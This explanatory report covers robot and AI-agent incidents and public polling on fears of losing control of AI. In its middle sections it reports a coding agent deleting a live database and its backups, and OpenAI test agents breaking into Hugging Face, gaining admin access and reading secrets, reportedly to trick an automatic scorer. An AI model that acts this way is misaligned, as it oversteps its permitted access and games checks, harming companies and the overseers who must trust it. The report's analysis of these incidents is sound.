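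A company that stays in business can also fail to respond to a reported flaw. In May 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted the Chinese robot maker Unitree about a flaw that let a person within wireless range take complete control of its robots. It affected two four-legged and two humanoid models, and a hijacked robot could take over others nearby. Unitree stopped answering in July, and the researchers went public on September 20, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Nine days later Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

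Makris warned that an attacker could also secretly stop a robot from accepting new firmware, its built-in software. The update would then fail on the robots that most needed it. The researchers had demonstrated this weakness themselves, and the article does not describe criminals using it. Police in Nottinghamshire had begun testing one of the affected models, and Makris said they ignored his attempts to warn them.

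A year later, another researcher disclosed two further flaws in a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not verify from any accessible Unitree guidance which firmware version fixed them. An owner might therefore have a repaired robot without knowing it, or wrongly believe that the latest update had fixed the flaws.

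### When the system is faster than the people

In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, so nobody could realistically have used an off switch in time. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

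Even so, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the company that hosted the database, said it had recovered the database and that the customer was running again with all its data. He also explained that a person who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but a deletion ordered by software took effect at once. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. An agent can still order a deletion as quickly as before, but people have time to catch the mistake before it becomes permanent.

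A delay of this kind helps with deletion, where the harm comes from losing the only copy, but it can't help after an agent has copied something secret or a robot has let somebody fall.

Although the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted for days, people still responded too slowly. The attackers were not a deployed system, because OpenAI was testing them internally, but they damaged another company's working service. The table combines the dates given by Axios and Forlini.

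| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 8–13 | The main attack begins and reaches its peak in the last three days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents caused it |
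| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An internal tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day |

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack peaked, but didn't learn of its own part until a week after the peak. During that week, the company could not bring its agents back under its direction because it didn't know what they had done. That is a loss of control by the looser definition but not by the strict one, since the company regained control fairly soon after it understood the problem. On July 19, though, agents were still active and obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Over the whole episode, they could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its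 security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log. If the agents spread these evenly over the three-day peak, they acted about once every 15 seconds. Multiplying speed by human delay, as Wiener did, gives about 40 actions if a responder arrives after ten minutes and over 11,000 if the responder returns after a 48-hour weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

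Its staff also needed AI to work out what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

### When the repair works but the harm remains

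By most standards, Hugging Face contained the attack. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that others download. OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research prototype that had taken part, encrypted it and restricted access to it.

But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. A company can make a stolen password worthless by changing it, but as with the leaked private image, it can't be sure that every copy of stolen code is gone. OpenAI reported that the agents had used an account on an outside service to store data, though nobody has shown that the code spread any further.

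A useful test of whether harm can be undone is whether somebody can return the victims to roughly where they were, without unreasonable expense or effort. The test leaves out lost time, such as the 30 hours PocketOS's customers lost, because counting it would make even minor delays irreversible harm. SaaStr and PocketOS come close to passing. Moxie's owners pass only if they installed the last update and can run a server at home. Hugging Face recovered its machines but can't make the exposed information secret again. A resident with a broken hip may never walk as she did before, even if the maker repairs every robot within the hour.

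For robots in private homes, the record so far consists mostly of warnings. *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists NEO as a privacy hazard because of its cameras, microphones and the remote operators who can see into the home. According to the entry, nobody had reported actual harm.

This is weak evidence about safety, because hardly anyone had the robot. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that the maker planned to deliver the first ones to private American customers by the end of 2026. NEO weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kg) and can lift up to 154 pounds (70 kg), according to the same article. The lawyer writing for Mondaq, however, says people already use many humanoids at home. Even if he is right, these are early products, and a rare fault could easily have gone unnoticed.

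### European rules on updates and control

Two European Union laws make parts of the repair process mandatory. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including connected robots. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. For products that go on sale from December 11, 2027, they must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and generally provide free security updates.

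These duties would have covered only part of what went wrong with Unitree and Moxie. The 24-hour rule applies to flaws that attackers are using, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it. A manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Embodied did warn its users, but the law cannot make a defunct company write a patch.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, covers physical safety and requires control systems to withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a dangerous situation. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. This comes close to banning faults that people can't correct, but it doesn't ban machines whose faults could cause irreversible harm. The regulation also exempts many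 household appliances, and it isn't clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as one.

### Why these cases cannot show how often systems fail

Case reports rarely include how much a system was used, so readers usually can't calculate its failure rate. For example, 20 known database deletions by coding agents (an invented figure) would be one per 5,000 tasks if the agents had carried out 100,000 tasks, but one per 500,000 if they had carried out ten million. The first rate would be alarming, but many businesses might accept the second.

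The number of known failures depends on who looks for them and who reports them. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. These disclosures may have come because more models had started doing this, or because companies had begun to check old records and felt pressure to publish what they found. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Vivid cases can make failures seem common, although the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

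Counting entries in incident databases doesn't solve the problem. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although PocketOS's host says the company has all its data back. The separate AI Incident Database files The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) under a heading that also mentions data loss, but Lemkin recovered the data. A researcher who relied on these labels would count two losses that had largely been reversed.

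The explanation for a failure can also change. In July, OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request. Five weeks after OpenAI's statement, they concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, as Forlini reports. An engineer who trusted the July account might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed the main reason for the attack.

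Many of the details also come from companies with interests to protect, including OpenAI, Railway and Replit. Calculating a usable failure rate would require figures from the same companies on how many hours their robots work and how many tasks their agents complete, including on days when nothing went wrong.

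## What people fear from social robots

Few people have had contact with a social robot. Horstmann and Krämer (2019) surveyed 433 people online for *Great Expectations?*, and only 46 had. By contrast, 265 had come across a robot vacuum cleaner or lawnmower, and respondents remembered an average of nine robots from a list of 25 film and television characters. So most of what people say about social robots concerns machines they have imagined or seen on a screen.

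### What people say in interviews

Before the survey, Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students at a European university, aged 20 to 31. They asked where the students expected to meet robots in daily life, what robots would be able to do in about 50 years, and whether robots would have emotions and intentions of their own. Seven of the 13 brought up robots rising against humans, and nine mentioned robot films. When asked at the end for the most important advantage and risk of social robots, three students said the main risk was that people might lose control of the robots, which could then revolt.

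Seven of the 13 students therefore had the fear in mind, but fewer than a quarter chose it as the main risk. This is similar to the gap between rating and ranking questions, although 13 students are too few to show how common either answer is. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 27 percentage points.

An earlier question may also have influenced the students' answers. Shortly before asking about risks, the interviewers had asked them to imagine their own robot suggesting something it would prefer to do before an assigned task. People who have just pictured a robot with preferences are probably more likely to name disobedience as the danger.

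Twelve of the 13 said they did not expect robots to have a will or consciousness of their own. Three said they did, so at least two must have said both. People can apparently fear a rebellion by machines they don't expect to have a will. They may consider it very unlikely but catastrophic, or they may think of the film plot whether or not they believe it.

A longer conversation gives people time to reconsider a first reaction like this. *Perceptions and acceptability of use of robotics technology* (Ogunshakin, Roberts and Busby, 2019) describes a public dialogue on robots in care that the British government's business department held in December 2018. For a week, 31 people discussed robots in an online forum, where they read new material in stages and could question four specialists from universities and a trade union. Another 31 people, who had little internet access or little confidence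 in using it, joined 90-minute focus groups in Nottingham and Belfast.

Some participants feared that robots would take over, and they linked this fear to films and television of the 1980s and 1990s. One woman wondered whether she had seen too many science fiction films. As the dialogue went on, some of these participants began to question the takeover story and talked about robots in current use instead. Ogunshakin and colleagues report that worries about physical harm from malfunctions persisted, however, as did worries about job losses and the loss of human contact.

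When the forum's organisers asked how people felt about the speed of robot development, the most common answers were "curious", "interested" and "sceptical", so fear of a takeover wasn't the prevailing mood.

People's comfort with a robot depended partly on how much harm it could do if it went wrong. They were relaxed about a robot vacuum cleaner, whose faults might cause a minor injury at home. A surgical robot could kill a patient, but they still thought it well worth developing, partly because a surgeon controls it the whole time. They also saw value in a hospital robot that delivers drugs by itself, but they worried that nobody would check the dose or the patient. One man pointed out that a mistake could kill people.

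Human oversight reassured people about robots that break as well as robots that don't follow commands, but it helps only if the person in charge can step in before the harm happens.

Pepper, the humanoid robot that worked at the German supermarket, revived some people's fear of a robot takeover. The organisers had said it adapts its conversation to what it learns about a person and detects emotions from faces and voices. Several participants found its ability to learn unsettling, and participants expressed a lot of concern about losing control if it became more intelligent than humans.

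In the focus groups, by contrast, some people said there was no need to fear robots because people make them, and robots can only be as harmful as their developers allow. In 1960, Wiener attributed a similar belief to the man in the street. The belief is reassuring only as far as developers can be trusted, and many respondents to the *Scary Robots* survey did not trust them.

### What people fear after working with robots

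People who have used robots at work can rely less on imagination when asked about them. In an online questionnaire, 391 such employees described in their own words what they feared about working with robots in future. Two thirds were in Britain and most of the rest were in the United States. Researchers sorted the answers into nine main kinds of fear, and one answer could count towards several.

| Fear | Mentions |
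|---|---|
| Job loss, changed roles and mass unemployment | 165 |
| Unreliability, meaning breakdowns and mistakes | 94 |
| Safety, including injury, hacking and privacy | 61 |
| Ethics and poor automated decisions | 45 |
| Less human contact and team spirit | 44 |
| Extra work and costs | 33 |
| Loss of skills and self-worth | 31 |
| Robot takeover | 31 |
| War and weapons | 5 |

Employees mentioned unreliability three times as often as takeover. At most 31 people, or 8% of the sample, mentioned takeover, and fewer feared a rebellion, because the category includes people who meant that robots would take over the world of work. Still, a few described robots that turn against humans or threaten their survival, so experience of real robots doesn't remove the fear entirely.

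The ranking partly reflects the wording of the question, which was about fears connected with the respondent's current job and so made job loss a more likely answer. The question also presupposed that respondents had fears, and some may have searched for one because they were being paid to answer. Even so, 65 said they had none. The robots they had used included packaging, logistics and laboratory machines as well as service robots, so the answers are better evidence about workplace robots in general than about companion or care robots.

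The categories also overlap, which matters for the fear of permanent harm. Unreliability ranges from a floor cleaner that keeps getting stuck to a health care mistake that could be fatal. One employee feared that a robot might make a mistake that nobody would notice for a long time. This is close to the fear of an uncorrectable error, because people can't start to repair a fault they don't know about.

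### What the attitude scales measure

Interviews and open questions show what people think of, but not how strongly they feel about it. Psychologists measure that strength with attitude scales. Respondents say how much they agree with each of a series of statements, and researchers average the answers into a score.

Many robotics researchers use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale. Its statements cover meeting robots, their influence on society, and robots that have emotions. For example, people say whether they would feel nervous just standing in front of a robot. The scale measures general dislike or unease, so a person could score high on it without thinking robots are dangerous.

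The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire is about humanoid robots, and its name recalls Asimov's "Frankenstein complex". To measure general anxiety, Horstmann and Krämer used 13 of its statements, including "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me". They also wrote 12 statements about situations from science fiction, such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans".

Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.92 for general anxiety and 2.62 for the science fiction situations, so people were slightly closer to disagreeing than agreeing with both. They were about as hopeful as they were anxious, averaging 2.86 on six hopeful statements, such as that humanoid robots can make life easier. The respondents were mostly young, well-educated Europeans, and 71% were women. Of the 433 respondents, 187 did not expect robots ever to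 be more intelligent than humans, an answer that might be less common today.

A general anxiety score is hard to interpret. Someone who agrees that humanoid robots scare them and "I don't know why" could be picturing a robot that attacks people, drops them, or has unpleasantly empty eyes. The British participants often called humanoid robots creepy because they looked human but seemed to lack empathy or personality. That is a real objection, but it differs from the fear that robots will hurt somebody. Naneva argues in a doctoral thesis that people's varied ideas of what a robot is may explain some of the variation in their attitudes.

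A different scale asks about autonomy more directly. In May 2015, 1,541 American adults from a nationally representative panel completed a survey of fears, and 1,489 of them answered four questions about how afraid they were of:

- robots that decide and act for themselves
- losing human jobs to robots
- artificial intelligence
- people relying on AI to get work done

The answers ran from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), and the average was 1.93, just short of "slightly afraid". Researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups: 44% were not afraid, 30% were slightly afraid, 16.5% were afraid and 9.5% were very afraid. The researchers describe the last two groups, which together make up 26%, as having a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI.

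Only the first of the four questions concerns a robot that acts independently. The researchers combined all four because people who feared one of these things tended to fear the others, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. They concluded that the public doesn't distinguish between fear of robots and fear of AI. That may be right, but the questions also shared a format and a set of answers, which can make responses more alike. The combined score also can't distinguish a cashier who is afraid for her job from a retired man who is afraid that a robot will ignore him. The 26% is therefore not the share of Americans who feared losing control of robots.

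### How much films explain

If science fiction caused these fears, people who watched more of it should be more afraid. In the American survey, they were only slightly more afraid. Watching science fiction had a correlation of 0.06 with the combined fear score, which means the two shared about 0.4% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Fear of drones had a correlation of 0.36 with the same score, so those two shared about 13%.

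The result may be weak partly because a single question covered how often people watched science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies. Someone who watched a lot of vampire dramas but no science fiction would have counted as heavily exposed.

Horstmann and Krämer had a more precise measure. They counted how many of nine hostile robots each person remembered, among them HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the Terminator. People who knew more of these villains agreed more strongly with statements about robots breaking free. The standardised coefficient was 0.28, which means that one standard deviation more knowledge of villains (2.6 robots) went with 0.28 standard deviations more fear. A standard deviation of the fear score was 0.74 points, so the difference is

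0.28 × 0.74 ≈ 0.2 points

on the five-point scale. Knowing more villains did not predict general anxiety about humanoid robots. There, the clearest predictor was enthusiasm for technology, and enthusiasts were less anxious.

Films may therefore give people ideas about how robots could go wrong without making them much more uneasy about robots in general. The evidence for this is modest. All the predictors together, including contact with real robots and confidence with technology, explained less than 6% of the variation in fears of robots breaking free. It is also unclear whether films cause these fears, because people who already fear robots might find robot villains more memorable. And everyone answered the questions about films first, so spending several minutes thinking about killer robots may have affected their answers about their fears.

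### Robots that can refuse an order

Experiments are better at showing cause, because researchers can change what people believe about a robot and measure the effect. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

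People who believed that the robots could disregard commands then saw robots in general as more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety (which the researchers call realistic threats) and to people's sense of what makes humans distinctive (identity threats). They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

Złotowski and colleagues also examined whether the perceived threat explained the change in attitudes, using a method called mediation analysis. In its simplest form, it splits the effect of the description into two parts:

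total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here a is how much the description raises perceived threat, and b is how much opposition to research rises with each extra point of perceived threat among people who received the same description. Suppose, with invented figures, that calling the robots autonomous raises perceived threat by 0.5 points, each point of threat goes with 0.4 more points of opposition, and opposition rises by 0.3 points in total. Then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of the increase come through perceived threat, and the other 0.1 arises in other ways.

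In the real data, both kinds of threat accounted for part of the effect, and realistic threats were often the stronger of the two. This suggests that people turned against robotics research more because they feared for jobs, resources or safety than because they felt less special. But the experimenters controlled only the description, not how threatened each person felt, so b, the link between feeling threatened and opposing the research, is a correlation. It could partly reflect people who already disliked robots and rated them as threatening for that reason.

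A bigger problem with reading the result as a fear of losing control is that the description combined two abilities, acting without instructions and ignoring instructions that people give. A robot vacuum cleaner acts without instructions but stops when its owner presses the button. To separate the two abilities, the researchers would have needed another group who believed that the robots acted on their own but always obeyed. The measure of realistic threat has a similar problem. It includes threats to jobs and resources, so a person could score high on it by imagining an efficient warehouse robot.

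In an Austrian experiment, 102 participants watched a robot help a person assemble a mixer. The robot could take the initiative in one version and could only follow commands in the other. People who thought of robots as highly capable of acting on their own had more negative attitudes towards them when they felt they had little control over the collaboration. People may therefore tolerate a robot's initiative as long as they still feel in charge when working with it.

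A robot's abilities can also make people feel threatened. In an experiment by Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues, people saw robots as more threatening after watching an android that could supposedly outperform humans. A robot might outperform humans while obeying every order, so some of the unease about advanced robots would presumably remain even if engineers could guarantee obedience.

All three experiments used videos. They show that a description can change what people say about robots, but they did not test how people would feel after living with one for a year.

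### Which tasks people find threatening

Whether people accept a robot may depend on its task, such as fetching water or deciding who sees a doctor. For *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, Aymerich-Franch and Gómez (2024) surveyed 1,092 people in the European Union between March and July 2022 about robots that assist people through social interaction. For each of 26 tasks that such robots already perform in health care, respondents rated the threat to human autonomy, privacy, safety, fairness, the well-being of society and accountability from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

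No median rating was above 3. The most threatening tasks were triage (deciding how urgently patients need treatment) and refusing people entry to a building, for example because they have a fever. Both had medians of 3 for human autonomy, safety and accountability. Privacy was the most widespread concern, with a median of 3 for eight tasks. Safety had a median of 3 for four tasks, and human autonomy, the closest of the six concerns to loss of control, had a median of 3 for two.

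The danger in triage and in refusing entry lies in the robot's decision, since neither task requires it to touch anybody. A robot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and sends the patient to the back of the queue could do permanent harm while working as its designers intended. People seem to understand this, since they rated triage a greater safety threat than most of the other tasks.

The public may be more afraid than the medians suggest. A median of 2 means that at least half of respondents chose 1 or 2, but nearly half could still have chosen 4 or 5. On a separate 12-item scale of fear of robots, the average was 2.22 out of 5. Most respondents had a fairly positive view of robots, yet about 60% totally agreed that robots need careful management.

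People were also less willing to support robots for groups they considered more vulnerable. The table shows average ratings for some of these groups. Support is rated from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely), and a higher vulnerability score means respondents considered the group more vulnerable.

| Person receiving care | Vulnerability | Support for robot assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious adult in hospital | 2.32 | 3.18 |
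| Healthy older adult living alone | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| Older patient in hospital | 3.52 | 3.09 |
| Child in hospital | 3.82 | 2.81 |
| Older adult with dementia in a care centre | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Autistic child at home | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Unconscious adult in hospital | 4.02 | 2.80 |

Aymerich-Franch and Gómez did not ask people for their reasons. One possible reason is that an unconscious patient or a small child may not be able to tell a robot to stop, or tell anybody afterwards what it did. Another possible reason comes from the British dialogue, where many people felt that vulnerable patients have the greatest need for human company. Both may apply. The pattern is also weaker among individuals than the averages suggest. The correlations between how vulnerable a person thought a group was and how far they supported robots for that group ranged from about −0.07 to −0.17.

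The sample poorly represents the people care robots would serve. The average age was 28, only six respondents were retired, and more than a third had a background in computer science, engineering or robotics. An 85-year-old who might have to rely on such a robot could have different worries. The survey also took place months before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show whether people now imagine social robots as more capable, or fear them more.

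### The missing question about permanent errors

No survey seems to have asked people directly how much they fear that a social robot will develop a fault nobody can repair or cause harm nobody can undo. The evidence comes from questions and comments about malfunctions, unreliability, hacking and safety, and each of these measures something slightly different.

A malfunction can be anything from a vacuum cleaner scratching a table leg to a care robot dropping a resident. The British dialogue came closest to addressing whether errors can be undone, because it found that people cared about how severe a malfunction could be. But severity is different from permanence, since a broken arm usually heals, while a leaked recording can't be taken back even though it injures nobody.

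Worries about unreliability have more to do with how often a robot fails than with whether its errors can be undone. If a robot freezes every morning and works again after a restart, it is unreliable but does no lasting damage. A robot that lifts residents safely for five years and then drops one is very reliable by most standards, but that one failure could do lasting damage.

People who mention hacking tend to mean that an intruder might steal data or spy on them through the robot. A general question about hacking can't show whether they have also thought of an intruder who blocks the repair, which the flaw in Unitree's robots would have allowed. None of these surveys included a question about robots whose maker has closed, as happened to families with a Moxie.

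Questions about safety usually leave out what happens after an accident. The British participants raised this themselves, asking who would be accountable for malfunctions, particularly where robots care for vulnerable people. Accountability can't undo an injury, though it can bring compensation and perhaps a safer robot.

A pollster could easily write a better question by describing a care robot that lets a resident fall and varying two details. The resident either recovers fully or never walks unaided again, and the maker either repairs every robot within a day or cannot find the cause. Each respondent would read one of the four versions, chosen at random, and say how worried they would be about using such robots.

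| Share very worried (all figures invented) | Maker repairs the fault | Maker cannot find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resident recovers | 30% | 45% |
| Resident never walks unaided again | 50% | 75% |

In this example, permanent injury raises the share by 20 points when the maker repairs the fault and by 30 points when it can't, so each problem makes the other worse. With 1,000 respondents, about 500 would read about a full recovery and 500 about a permanent injury. A difference of more than about six points between those two groups would be unlikely to come from chance alone. Testing whether the two problems reinforce each other is harder because it compares four groups of 250, and a 10-point gap like the one between the 20- and 30-point increases could easily be due to chance. A pollster would need several thousand respondents to test this.

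Such a survey would still prompt people to think about permanent harm. To find out whether they think of it unprompted, researchers could reread existing open-ended answers, such as those of the 391 employees, and count how many people mention irreversible damage.

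## Polls that ask directly how worried people are

Pollsters rarely ask about robots that do permanent harm, but they often ask about AI getting out of human control. Several asked Americans about this in September and October 2026, after agents from OpenAI and other developers broke into outside systems.

### Pace and human control

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled American adults on September 24–28. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

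People can call something important without worrying about it, just as a calm airline passenger would call it extremely important that the plane has enough fuel. Still, people did not rate every goal this highly. Only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was job loss, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". A ranking question would have recorded only his concern about job loss.

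The question about pace doesn't quite measure worry either. A woman in New Mexico expected AI to keep progressing fast but said the speed didn't really bother her. Some press reports blurred this distinction. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 70% of people under 30 think the technology should be slowed, but that figure appears to come from the question of whether AI was developing too fast.

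### Machines that act alone and people who misuse them

The September poll for CBS News covered something closer to the fear of losing control. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

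A high level of concern about AI in a poll therefore doesn't always reflect a fear of disobedient machines. A fraudster's voice-cloning program does what he tells it to do, and his victims would be safer if it refused. Some people who want AI to stay under human control may also care a great deal about which humans control it.

Others may mainly distrust AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 73% of respondents worried that these companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, The Straits Times reported. The question covered any serious harm, so respondents could have been worried about rogue agents, careless testing, fraud or all of them.

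CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear for jobs may make people see other dangers in AI, or people who distrust AI in general may expect it to take jobs. One poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but the link suggests that some answers about dangerous machines partly reflect a general view of AI.

### Questions about human extinction

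Politico asked more than 2,000 adults in September about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent (Landymore, 2026). The article's title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes these judgements of likelihood as fear, and "now" suggests a change that one poll can't show.

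Other polls on the same subject produced very different figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that asked about extinction as one of several risks. Government Technology gives the result of a similar question that Reuters and Ipsos asked in August 2025.

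| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | about two thirds |
| AI could risk the future of humankind | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 58% |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
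| Almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 17% |

The polls differ in date and sample, but much of the gap between their figures probably comes from how strong an answer has to be to count. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity could tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, Politico that the chance is moderate, and The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The same belief would then count toward the highest figures but not the lowest.

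The word "could" makes the Politico figures harder to interpret. Many people would be almost certain that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity, but far fewer that they will. If respondents read the AI question the same way, even the 17% includes some people who think AI could end humanity but doubt that it will.

These questions also reveal little about how people think AI might contribute to extinction. It could escape control, or somebody could use an obedient system to design a virus. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about the danger were a marketing stunt, but people could believe this and still see a danger.

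### The wording behind a famous 67%

In August 2025, newspapers and websites reported that two thirds of Americans feared AI would have uncontrollable consequences. The figure, 67%, comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted on August 13–18 of 4,446 adults from a randomly recruited panel. The margin of error was ±1.5 points, so the figure is fairly precise, but it is harder to tell what those respondents had agreed to.

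Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes the poll item as a claim that AI will have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control". 67% of respondents agreed, 14% disagreed, and about 19% were unsure or did not answer. Futurism shortened the claim to consequences "beyond our control", and Government Technology described those who agreed as "afraid".

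The item is about the consequences of AI, which people can lose control of even when the systems work exactly as instructed. Few people would say that anyone controlled social media's effects on politics or teenagers, even though the companies that built it never lost control of their servers. Someone who expects AI to disrupt the job market in ways no government can manage could agree with the statement without imagining a rogue system.

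The statement also combines two claims, since consequences can be unpredictable but easy to control once people see them. Agreeing with it expresses a belief about the future, which some people may hold without much worry. So the 67% is weak evidence of how many Americans feared losing control of the AI systems themselves.

In the same poll, 77% of respondents worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% worried about the electricity it uses, according to a Reuters story published by Newsmax. Two thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions.

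The figures for political chaos and job loss count people who said they were concerned, whereas the 67% counts people who agreed with a prediction, so they are not directly comparable. The small gap between the 71% for job loss and the 67% could come from this difference in question format.

### Worries that can be compared

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll allows a fairer comparison, because people judged each danger the same way. These are the shares who saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to each danger.

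| Possible consequence | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The item about decisions describes a passive loss of control, and almost twice as many people saw a high risk of this as of extinction. A poll that measured fear of losing control only by asking about extinction would therefore miss a more common concern. The hacking item is ambiguous. After the summer's attacks, it could have reminded people of agents acting by themselves, but it also fits a criminal using a capable tool.

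"High risk" mixes likelihood with severity. Some people might call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk because so much is at stake, while others would use the phrase only for things that will probably happen. The low figure for extinction suggests that many people based their answers mainly on likelihood.

A US survey published in 2025 measured concern on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more concern. The average was 5.34 for AI influence on elections, 4.42 for robots becoming sentient, and 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, for robots caring for the elderly.

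An average of 4.00 could mean that most people were moderately concerned, or that some were alarmed and others indifferent. It also doesn't show what concerned them, which might have been loneliness rather than injury. A sentient robot (one that has feelings or experiences) could still obey its owner, so the 4.42 doesn't directly measure fear of disobedience.

The comparison does show that people distinguished among dangers. They worried more about elections, where the problem is familiar and the culprits are human, than about either kind of robot. The gap between elections and care robots was 1.34 points, more than a fifth of the scale's range.

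A survey by the polling company Verasight shows what a single percentage can hide. It asked 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025, "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" One of the issues was "AI dominating humans". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% were concerned. The full answers were:

- extremely concerned, 21.1%
- very concerned, 20.0%
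- somewhat concerned, 28.3%
- not at all concerned, 25.3%
- unfamiliar with the topic, 5.3%

The two strongest answers together account for 41%. The scale also had three degrees of concern but only one way to express a lack of it. Someone who was slightly uneasy would probably have chosen "somewhat concerned" and been counted in the 69%. If "not very concerned" had been an option, some of these people might have chosen it and been counted as unconcerned.

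People also tend to see more danger for society than for themselves. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). This is well below the 71% who worried about permanent job losses nationwide, though that poll was taken ten months earlier.

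Poll questions about losing control of AI are nearly always about humanity or society. A pollster could ask whether people worry that an AI system will act against instructions when handling their own bank account, or in their own workplace or home. Reported worry might be lower, but it would be easier to compare with the worry about a job in the household.

### Whether worry rose after the summer's incidents

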